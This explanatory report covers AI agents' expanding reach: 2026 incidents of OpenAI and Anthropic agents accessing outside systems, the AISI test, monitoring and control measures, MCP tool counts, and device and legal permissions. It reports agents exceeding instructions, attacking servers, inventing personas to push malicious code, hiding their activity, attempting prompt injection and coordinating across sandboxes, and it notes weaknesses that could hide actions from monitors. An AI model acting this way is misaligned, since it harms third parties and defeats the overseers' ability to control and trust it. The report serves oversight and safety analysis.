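Andon ran one station per model, and ran each only once, so chance might explain why only Claude's became fixed on the Minneapolis shooting. Different events don't explain it, because all four stations could search the same months of news. A second Claude station could have settled on another cause or on none, and a second GPT station could have gone wrong.

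Even if half of all GPT stations went badly wrong, Andon would have had an even chance of seeing one that didn't. If *n* stations all run without a serious failure, the result rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only failure rates above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For one station, the upper limit on the failure rate is 95%, so almost any rate remains possible. Ten stations without a failure would lower the limit to 26%, and thirty would lower it to about 10%.

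A controlled version would therefore need many stations per model, with the same model version and surrounding program throughout. Andon changed the model versions and moved the stations to the software it uses for its shop and café. Researchers could also replay archived news, giving some stations the January shooting and others a quieter month, to test Andon's guess that the cause was arbitrary. They could clear the past scripts on half the stations to see how much of the repetition came from feedback, and drop "forever" from some prompts to see whether that word encouraged the talk of quitting. The runs would have to be long, because Claude's March broadcast came nearly three months after the stations began.

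The researchers would also have to define failures in advance and check a random sample of broadcasts for them, because few listeners would notice if GPT's station gave the wrong release year for a record, though anyone can hear a station repeat a catchphrase 229 times a day. Ordinary automated stations and human hosts would provide a baseline for both kinds of mistake. The stations could broadcast only to a closed panel of paid listeners, some of whom would try to manipulate the hosts, so that another incident like the marching song would not reach the public.

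## Live internet access and OpenAI's 2026 pause on tool use

Most of the AI systems described so far gained channels over time, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic removed some after agents in tests and training runs reached outside systems without authorization. The agents generally had an ordinary assignment, such as finding a fact or solving a security exercise, and went beyond it while trying to finish. OpenAI took the broadest step in September, when it stopped nearly all tool use by its most capable models for 11 days.

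### Four incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that posted its work on GitHub. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* covers an agent that entered an Australian Medicare portal and another that questioned an outside chatbot. Dalmacija Danas' *OpenAI zaustavio rad na najnaprednijim AI modelima* describes the damage from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August 2026 incident report gives the dates of that attack.

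| Incident | Date | Open channel | Effect | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub post | Not given; OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July | Public GitHub, from a test meant to report only to staff | A new training method became public | OpenAI, which quickly closed the post |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | The live web | The agent opened public and non-public files | OpenAI, on 11 August |
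| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The live internet, from a cyber test meant to be sealed | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Outside chatbot | 20 September | A gap in a training run's network restrictions | The agent sent 19 messages to a public chatbot | An automated monitor, after about 15 minutes |

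The GitHub post did little obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. The agent was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had found a better method. OpenAI had told it to report only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules for entrants instead and posted the method on GitHub. By the time OpenAI closed the post, other entrants had seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it, including one from another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

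An agent at the Medicare portal was looking for information about public spending on medicines. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI found the incident 54 days later, during a review of its models' past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that.

The same summer, OpenAI's agents overstepped their instructions on US government sites. One agent was assigned to gather information, but it also posted what it found elsewhere on the internet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission had already made that information public.

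The September agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post and was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. A human reviewer began looking at the monitor's alert within three minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shutdown had failed, so staff had to end the run by hand. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI had announced a month earlier that teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes.

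OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Its monitoring had missed some of them or underrated their seriousness. Sometimes OpenAI's process had counted an attempt to reach outside as failed because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though a request sends something out whether or not it brings back anything useful.

### The UK test with the internet left on

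In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents live internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge, with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure everything the models could do.

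In 10 of the runs, about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in about 21% of its runs. That figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. AISI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, but they could still communicate through GitHub because they could all read and write to it.

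Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people, and used accounts in their names to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people and attempted prompt injection by planting instructions for other AI coding tools.

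AISI found that the behaviour caused no real-world harm, but said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Within an hour, staff had ended every run. The team was using general security monitoring, since AISI had built nothing to watch the agents during the test.

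Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents did not break out of their sandboxes. AISI had granted internet access for downloads, and the same connection let an agent open accounts and write to strangers. Nobody had told the agents not to do either. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, which may have encouraged agents to look outside them, but some agents overstepped even with the correct instructions.

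The results are weak evidence of how often a commercial product would behave this way. People cannot buy these models in the configurations AISI tested, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. AISI also can't tell how far the agent treated the people it contacted as part of a fictional exercise. However, filters for dangerous cyber activity cover only part of what happened. They might well have blocked the malicious code, but a polite message from an invented colleague doesn't look like an attack, and the agent in the Medicare portal was not doing a cyber exercise.

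### Restoring access with closer monitoring

The model behind the GitHub post could work unattended for very long periods, and it often kept trying when it met obstacles that would have stopped earlier models. OpenAI paused staff access to the model after several failures during limited internal use, and had restored access by the time it described the post.

Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions. A check on individual actions can approve reading a private file and later posting a summary, but miss that the two steps together disclose private information. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions better over long tasks. Summer Yue had lost part of her inbox because an agent failed to do this.

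OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more misbehavior than the old safeguards, and OpenAI rated everything it missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so its low rating may be partly due to luck.

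On 20 July OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, it linked the Hugging Face attack to agents it had run in a cyber evaluation. A monitor that worked for one model in internal use did not protect every place where OpenAI ran agents.

### Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. An outside company had mistakenly left internet access open in its test environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one model stopped its attack after detecting that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

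Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that outside evaluations had resumed by the end of August under new conditions. Under those conditions, test environments should have no internet access by default, evaluators should confirm that each challenge can be solved, and a monitor should be able to stop a run in progress.

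Anthropic also now recommends that evaluators tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, the prompts included the second statement when it was false. A model that believes it has no access may take a real website for part of the simulation, whereas an instruction not to access the internet still applies if someone has left a connection open.

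### OpenAI's pause on tools

OpenAI disclosed its own pause on 25 September. The Los Angeles Times linked it to the incidents on US government sites, but OpenAI's report attributes it to the chatbot incident of 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for the most capable models, where inference means running a model that has already been trained. The wording leaves it unclear whether training without tools also had to stop.

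Removing tools was the quickest remedy because an operator can block tool calls from every copy of a model without knowing why one copy misused them. Correcting the model takes much longer because developers have to find the cause, retrain it and test the result.

OpenAI also had few other grounds for believing that the training run was safe. Its safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The chatbot incident disproved the first assumption, and the cases that monitoring missed cast doubt on the second. OpenAI could not be confident that its other runs were any safer until it had checked them.

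The words "defined broadly" also matter because a ban on web browsers alone would have left agents able to run code. OpenClaw's voice message in Marrakesh had already shown how much an agent can do with a command line and a network connection. The pause still had to allow some tool use, because OpenAI required further security testing before ending it and used teams of agents to do that testing.

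In August OpenAI said that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face attack it had already paused research runs that could execute code. Its new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. Halting cyber evaluations does less visible harm, because developers and governments use them to learn how dangerous a model is. AISI left internet access on because a human attacker would have it, and a test without it might underestimate what a model could do.

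### What the pause left in the model

Taking away a tool does not retrain the model that misused it. The September agent took a shortcut that needed no live internet connection. It guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a published test of how well agents find obscure information, then downloaded the test's data from its stored copy of the web and searched it for the answer.

According to IANS, OpenAI's training had already penalised the kind of behaviour the agent showed on 20 September. OpenAI decided not to train that model any further and to start a new run with additional alignment measures. On 28 September it also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the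 bar". Developers can't simply train persistence away, because it is valuable in a model that has to finish a week's work unattended.

To test where such behaviour might come from, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn a high score by cheating. Researchers then ran the model through simulated security exercises, in which another language model made up the result of every tool call. The model attacked simulated systems outside its sandbox. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. All of them had the same simulated tools, so the difference came from training. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause. It has since acknowledged that its checks before release did not detect misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed, so good behaviour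 in a simulation is only limited evidence that a model will behave well with live access.

### Training without the internet

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October but did not announce this until the 23rd. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI's agents got their other tools back, but that the company barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. After the September incident, OpenAI had also added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent a repeat.

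Before training resumed, OpenAI's testing agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists. The testing also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version.

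On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but that METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' past activity, and had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving them.

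## Counting agent tools to see reach grow

OpenAI learned what its agents had done by searching its own records. Nobody holds such records for all agents, so we need other evidence to tell whether agents in general are gaining reach. In March 2026, Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published a count of 177,436 tools that developers had put online for agents. The count was feasible because so many developers publish their tools in one format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

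### How MCP offers a tool to an agent

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how it works. The application that runs the model, known as the host, connects to one or more servers and requests a list of tools from each. Each entry has a name, a schema that sets out the inputs the tool needs, and sometimes a plain-language description. The host then passes the model's requests to the server, in the same loop that sent the message to Ana. Several developers may publish a tool for the same job. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools, from different servers, that send email through Gmail.

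### From 73,338 candidates to 177,436 tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and added the contents of Smithery, a public directory, which gave 73,338 candidates. Stein then dropped duplicates and any project without a star, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers whose documentation clearly described their tools.

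Claude then sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action, using each tool's name, description and inputs. For example, reading a file counts as perception and editing it counts as action. Claude also judged whether each server was narrow or general-purpose. A separate scale for payments ran from 0, for a server with no payment function, to 4, for one that executes payments directly.

To check Claude's labels, fourteen people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning labelled samples themselves without seeing its answers. Six labelled servers and eight labelled tools. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on perception, reasoning and action, and 83% on payments. They agreed only 72% of the time on whether a server was general-purpose, which is weak for a choice between two options.

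Stein estimated usage from download figures on NPM and PyPI, two sites that programmers install software from. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download data.

### What grew

| Measure | Earlier figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Action tools, share of usage | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of usage | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
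| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Most of the shift towards action came from software that controls a browser or a whole computer. The share of action tools rose even further among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists don't explain the shift. The rise in general-purpose tools is less certain, because it is only nine percentage points and depends on the label that people and Claude agreed on least.

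The number of payment servers grew 34-fold in 13 months, but the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold, so payments probably did not become a larger part of what agents can do. The absolute number of payment servers still matters to a financial regulator, especially because many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse.

Stein also estimated the stakes of action tools from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration, but high-stakes financial occupations had more tools than expected from the general pattern. An occupation's stakes are a loose guide to a tool's stakes, since the medical tools in the collection, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

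### A third of the tools and two-thirds of the downloads

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |

Developers publish many tools for looking things up, but few people install most of them. An invented example shows how this produces the gap. Suppose one browser server has 16 action tools and four reading tools, and people install it 900 times. Nine data servers have four reading tools each, and people install each server ten times. Action tools are then 16 of the 56 published tools, or 29%. Stein counts one installation as one use of every tool on the server, so action tools account for 14,400 of the 18,360 uses, or 78%. That share would be the same even if all 900 people used the browser only to read web pages.

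The real downloads are about as lopsided. The 13 most popular servers account for 79.3% of downloads on NPM, and the top 13 account for 42.9% on PyPI. The whole trend could therefore shift if a few browser servers became popular or one of them were mislabeled. Many other servers get little attention. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an earlier collection of about 14,000 servers and clients, most of which had fewer than ten stars.

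The first column covers all 177,436 tools, while the second covers only the 42,498 on servers with download data. Part of the gap between them could come from the kinds of server that developers package for NPM and PyPI.

### What "direct" leaves out

Stein uses "direct impact" to name the division into perception, reasoning and action, so an agent with only sensor-style tools has little direct impact almost by definition. The definition excludes harms like Marta's in the café, where a stranger's glasses recorded her.

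The definition also leaves out some output, such as the query a web search sends. According to MCP's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), developers can label a tool as read-only and, separately, as "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside parties. A web search could carry both labels. Two such labels would describe reach better than a single category, but they are optional and nobody verifies them, so a tool labelled read-only can still delete files.

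About 42% of the servers in Stein's collection had no action tools, but an agent using one of them may still be able to act, since a user can install a server that only reads mail next to one that controls a browser. A list of public tools doesn't record which ones people combine, and the combination was what mattered in EchoLeak and the sale of Robb's keyboard.

Sensing channels also spread very quickly, but output channels spread faster, so perception tools' share of downloads fell. Total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If 35% of the later figure was for perception and reasoning tools, that is 4.9 million, about 60 times the January 2025 total for tools of every kind.

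### Downloads, private tools and AI-written code

Stein's download data shows installations, not whether an agent then called the tool. A programmer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may add a download each time, while one who installs a server once and uses it daily for a year adds only one. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

The download figures exclude tools that companies build for their own agents and don't publish. They also exclude hosted services, which run on the provider's computers, so the user has no package to install. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* gives the example of Zapier, which advertises a catalogue of 30,000 tools across 7,000 services.

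Software and IT tools made up 67% of the published tools, and servers devoted mainly to them received 90% of the downloads. Part of this concentration comes from Stein's use of data from NPM and PyPI, whose main users are programmers. Hospitals could double the number of agents they use without visibly changing the totals.

Stein counted a project as AI-assisted if its first 30 days contained any trace of a coding agent, such as a line crediting it as co-author or a settings file for it. A server that an agent wrote entirely therefore counts the same as one where it fixed a typo. The search also misses a lot. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector judged that AI had written the documentation of 85, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those. Some coding agents sign their work automatically, so part of the rise in AI assistance from 6% to 62% may come from programmers switching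 to agents that leave a signature.

Even a perfect measure of AI assistance would not show whether agents are extending their own reach. Felix Krause had Codex write a program to search his messages, but he chose the channel himself. The agent that writes a server may also never use it. A log showing an agent writing a tool that nobody requested and then calling it would be evidence that the agent had extended its own reach. Such a tool might never reach GitHub, and Stein accepts that the method will stop being useful if agents start making their own tools as needed.

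### Larger and later counts

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published a count of 1,328,233 tools. They collected 124,267 servers from 17 directories and extracted the tools from the source code instead of the documentation. Their total is 7.5 times Stein's, but the difference doesn't measure growth over the eight months between the counts, because they searched far more places and included projects without a star.

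They assigned only 15% of tools to software development, while Stein assigned 67% to software and IT. Much of the difference is probably because they count infrastructure, data, the web and artificial intelligence as separate categories. They also had no download data, so their finding that most tools serve other fields doesn't mean that most tool use happens in those fields.

The most useful addition is a grouping of tools that do the same job. About 953,000 tools fell into 58,915 groups, with the 18 Gmail tools in one group. Counting groups measures reach better than counting tools, because another tool for sending Gmail gives agents almost nothing new. The grouping is imperfect, with 87% of a checked sample grouped correctly. It also shows that removing a channel by removing a tool would be hard, since 98.5% of the tools had at least one substitute and 74% had 20 or more.

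Any count goes out of date when developers change their servers, and Stein recorded each server only once. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, software packages or internet address between versions. About 41% had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes may be harmless rewording, but 370 servers had moved their connection to a different host. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a tool could go from reading files to deleting them without any change in the registry.

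Remote servers are even harder to inspect. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 of them and found that 82.9% of those it could reach were closed to automated security analysis. This is in large part because of login requirements, which protect a server's users but also keep out anyone trying to count its tools.

### The trial with UK financial authorities

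Stein's payment figures were part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. The method's main benefit is speed. A server that gives agents a wallet from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and a regulator watching GitHub could have started asking questions then. An official version followed in April, and Coinbase's website announced a wallet for agents in the middle of the year. Surveys of financial firms had still not picked up such wallets when Stein wrote.

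The regulator could not have learned from the count how much money agents were moving, or whether a person approved each payment. MCP leaves approval to the application. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) study 1,723 applications that use MCP servers and point out that the developers have no common conventions for human oversight.

A count of public tools is also weak evidence of what banks are doing. On 1 April 2026, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability told a parliamentary committee that financial firms did not seem to have adopted agents in a way that would threaten the whole system (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She added that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, and that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in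 payments and markets. Her assessment is consistent with the count of 1,578 public payment servers, because publishing a payment tool doesn't put it inside a bank. The Bank can ask about private tools in its regular survey of regulated firms. A public count helps with cases the survey would miss, such as someone at home whose agent trades cryptocurrency with a server from GitHub.

General-purpose tools weaken the method even for that person. An agent with a browser and a logged-in bank account can make a payment without a payment tool, and the count would record only the browser. Stein therefore suggests also tracking skills, the packages of instructions that OpenClaw's users share. A skill for paying invoices identifies the task even when the only tool it needs is a browser.

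## Permissions and laws that limit channels

A payment tool on GitHub gives an agent no access to anyone's money until somebody installs it and connects an account. The user can refuse access on the device or in the account's settings. An organisation that deploys an agent can refuse on behalf of everyone who works with the agent, and a legislature can restrict a channel for a whole country. The user usually knows the task best, but has the least time to decide and little reason to consider bystanders.

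### Controls on a device or account

The most familiar control is the prompt that appears when an app first tries to use a phone's camera or microphone. The operating system gives the app no data from the sensor until the user agrees. Devices and online accounts have several other controls, which limit different things.

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or microphone prompt | Which apps can use the sensor | What an app does with the recording |
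| Read-only access | Changes and messages through that connection | Passing on what the agent read through another connection |
| Access that expires | How long a forgotten grant lasts | Copies the agent made before the end date |
| Confirmation before sending | Messages the user would reject | Messages the user approves without reading |
| Log | Nothing at the time, but people can find mistakes later | Harm done before anyone reads it |

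These controls prevent different problems. Matt Robb needed a confirmation before Muse sent his address. Setting his "Allow Always" grant to expire after a month would not have helped, because the buyer was at his door within a day.

### One grant that covers every app

A Meta employee who did not recall giving Muse access to other apps was surprised when it reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, tested what had happened with help from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. Muse could read Signal messages on an Android phone and a Mac, but not on an iPhone. On Android it used its permission to see notifications, and on the Mac it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that help people with disabilities operate a computer. It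 had received these permissions during setup.

Phone makers designed permissions for single apps. The operating system normally keeps apps apart, so a game can't open a bank app's files, and users approve one app's access to one sensor or kind of data through a prompt. Notifications and the screen don't fit this scheme because every app uses them. Someone who lets an agent read notifications so that it can mention a delivery also lets it read their sister's messages when they appear there. If 30 apps show notifications and the agent can send data to three destinations, that one permission opens 90 possible routes for a leak.

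Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That can be true even though the employee was surprised, because users can't tell from a permission's name which of their conversations it covers. A colleague of hers had found that notification access was on by default, while Google says Android users must deliberately grant it.

Signal encrypts messages so that only the participants' devices can read them, but the app has to decrypt a message to display it, as Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*. An agent that can see the screen reads the same text as the user, so Muse did not need to break the encryption or reach Signal's servers.

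In 2025, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, illustrated the underlying problem with the example of an agent booking a concert for a group of friends. The agent would need access to a browser, a credit card, a calendar and the user's messages. TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* quotes her saying that this would take "something that looks like root permission", meaning the unrestricted control an administrator has over a computer.

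### Signal's screenshot block

By late 2026, operating system makers were building such agents themselves. Google's Intelligent Screen Context and Apple's Onscreen Awareness can both read the contents of apps by analysing the screen, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026). *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 20 November 2026) called these integrations "an existential threat to Signal". Although an app can refuse to work with another app, it can't separate itself from the operating system it runs on.

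Signal responded by restricting screenshots. On iPhones with iOS 27, a setting called "Block Siri AI" is on by default and stops screenshots and screen recordings inside the app. Users can turn it off or pause it for ten minutes. On Android, the block switches on when Signal detects an assistant trying to read the screen, but Signal cannot detect this on every manufacturer's phones. On Macs, Signal has no dependable way to stop screenshots and advises users to add Signal to a list of apps that Siri may not read, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*.

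Whittaker calls the protection incomplete. An agent might still read message data stored on the device, and a screenshot block would not have stopped Muse on Android, where it read notifications. Users can prevent this by hiding message text in notifications, but they have to know that an agent can read it there.

The block also protects a conversation only if everyone in it keeps it on. It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* points out that one person who turns it off can expose the rest. If each member of a group of *n* people independently keeps the block on with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is

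pⁿ

With *p* = 0.9, that is 81% for two people and about 35% for ten. Friends who care about privacy probably make similar choices, so the real figure for a group could be higher. Also, an unprotected phone exposes the chat only if an agent reads it.

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a documented way to block AI access to an app's screen, files and notifications. This would protect people who never open the settings, but it would let the developer overrule the user. For example, someone who can't easily type may want an assistant to read a Signal chat aloud and draft a reply, which the block could prevent. A shop could also use it to keep out agents that compare prices. Letting users override the block would avoid both problems, but the privacy of the other people in a chat would then depend on that user's choice.

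Udbhav Tiwari, who leads strategy at Signal, worries about governments as well as companies. In a Politico interview relayed by Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, he warned that a government could demand the data that agents collect instead of breaking encryption or planting spyware. He said the result could make Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations of US mass surveillance look like a joke. The comparison assumes that agents store what they read where a company can retrieve it. An assistant that processes the screen on the phone and then discards the text would leave governments much less to demand.

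### What a hospital should ask before granting email access

A deployer can settle many of these questions before any user sees a prompt. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, November 2025) is meant to help policymakers prepare for situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Because researchers do not yet understand well which model abilities or tendencies would lead to that, the playbook concentrates on conditions outside the model: its deployment context (what the system is for and where it runs), its affordances and its permissions.

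Suppose a hospital's scheduling assistant can read clinic calendars and send patients text reminders. It tells the booking manager that many patients reply by email and asks for access to the department's mailbox.

The hospital would first look at the deployment context, which is high-stakes even for a job like scheduling. Stix and colleagues ask deployers to trace how a failure could spread to connected systems. If the assistant misreads an email and cancels a scan, the surgeon may have no images on the day of the operation, and another program may already have reassigned the scanner slot.

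The next question is whether the task needs this affordance, access to a mailbox, at all. A link in the text reminder could let patients choose a new time, which would handle most changes without a mailbox. If the hospital still wants email, it should list everything the assistant could do with a mailbox, not only the intended use. The assistant could read test results and descriptions of symptoms, send email to anyone as the hospital, and delete messages. It would also receive password-reset emails for other services, which could give it access to those accounts too.

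Permissions then limit the assistant's access to the minimum the job requires. The hospital could create a separate address for rescheduling and let the assistant read only the messages sent there. The assistant could reply only to the address in the patient's record, using approved templates. This would also limit what the assistant could send out if a message contained planted instructions, which is the concern behind Meta's Rule of Two. The access could expire after a three-month trial unless someone renews it.

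The playbook also tells deployers to weigh the benefits of broader permissions against the loss of human oversight. A clerk who spends 30 seconds checking each of 200 daily email replies needs 100 minutes. If templates cover 90% of the replies and the clerk checks only the rest, the work takes 10 minutes. The hospital saves 90 minutes a day, but 180 replies go out without a human check, and a template can still contain the wrong date.

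Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate users into granting more access. This applies to the booking manager, who would have trouble noticing because the claim about email replies comes from the assistant. Someone who doesn't work with the assistant every day could instead check the mail server's own records and decide whether to grant access. Nobody has shown that a scheduling assistant would mislead its users to get a mailbox, but the check is still worthwhile because it would also catch an accidental error in the figures.

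Most failures in a booking office would count as what the playbook calls deviation, meaning harm that is relatively easy to contain and too small to be a national-level event. The playbook's scale runs from there to human extinction. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to keep widening what AI systems are allowed to do, until some have enough access to cause a serious loss of control if anything goes wrong. They argue that ordinary malfunctions could trigger this even if researchers found out how to give AI systems the right goals. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate how likely any particular scenario is. The hospital faces similar pressure, because a trial that saves 90 minutes a day will probably lead to a request for access to another mailbox.

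### Listing risks by capability

A hospital with 20 agents could compare them using the register in the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, helped to develop. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, the December 2025 paper that introduces the framework, lists risks by capability and explicitly rejects listing them by tool. Several tools can perform the same web search, and one GitHub tool server can both read and change code. Rules for each tool would be too detailed and soon go out of date. Tang and colleagues' finding that nearly every public tool has a substitute supports this choice.

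Under *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, an entry in the register connects a part of the system with a way it can fail and the harm that would follow. For the hospital's email access, entries could look like this:

| How it fails | Entry in the register | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a mistake | It sends a patient the wrong date for a scan | Patient safety |
| An outsider manipulates it | A planted instruction makes it reveal another patient's appointment | Data breach |
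| A tool malfunctions | The mail tool doesn't verify who is asking for a change | Impersonation |

The organisation then attaches technical controls to each entry to make the failure less likely or reduce its effects. Some controls are compulsory for every system. The framework's designers expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation has added several controls.

The framework also suggests keeping only risks supported by academic research or a real case. This keeps the register short, but it could exclude a new channel's risks until they have harmed someone. Few registers in 2025 would have included the risk of an assistant finding a stored key and uploading its owner's voice message. The framework also treats a system with more capabilities as inherently riskier. This works better as a rough guide than as a rule, because an agent needs only two capabilities to read a mailbox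 and leak it to strangers.

### What the EU's AI Act restricts

A deployer can ignore a playbook but not a law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, affects channels through several provisions.

| Provision | What it concerns | Effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Sensing faces, voices and emotions | Bans certain uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Annex XIII | A model's modalities and tools | Can bring a model under stricter rules | 2 August 2025 |
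| Article 50 | AI systems that talk to people, synthetic content, emotion sensing | Requires disclosure | 2 August 2026 |

Amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. They did not change the dates in the table, except to give providers of systems already on the market a few more months to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content.

**Annex XIII** of the EU AI Act lists criteria that the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. They include the model's size, its number of users, the kinds of input and output it handles, its autonomy and the tools it can access. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others. Designation does not remove any of a model's channels, but it requires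 the developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

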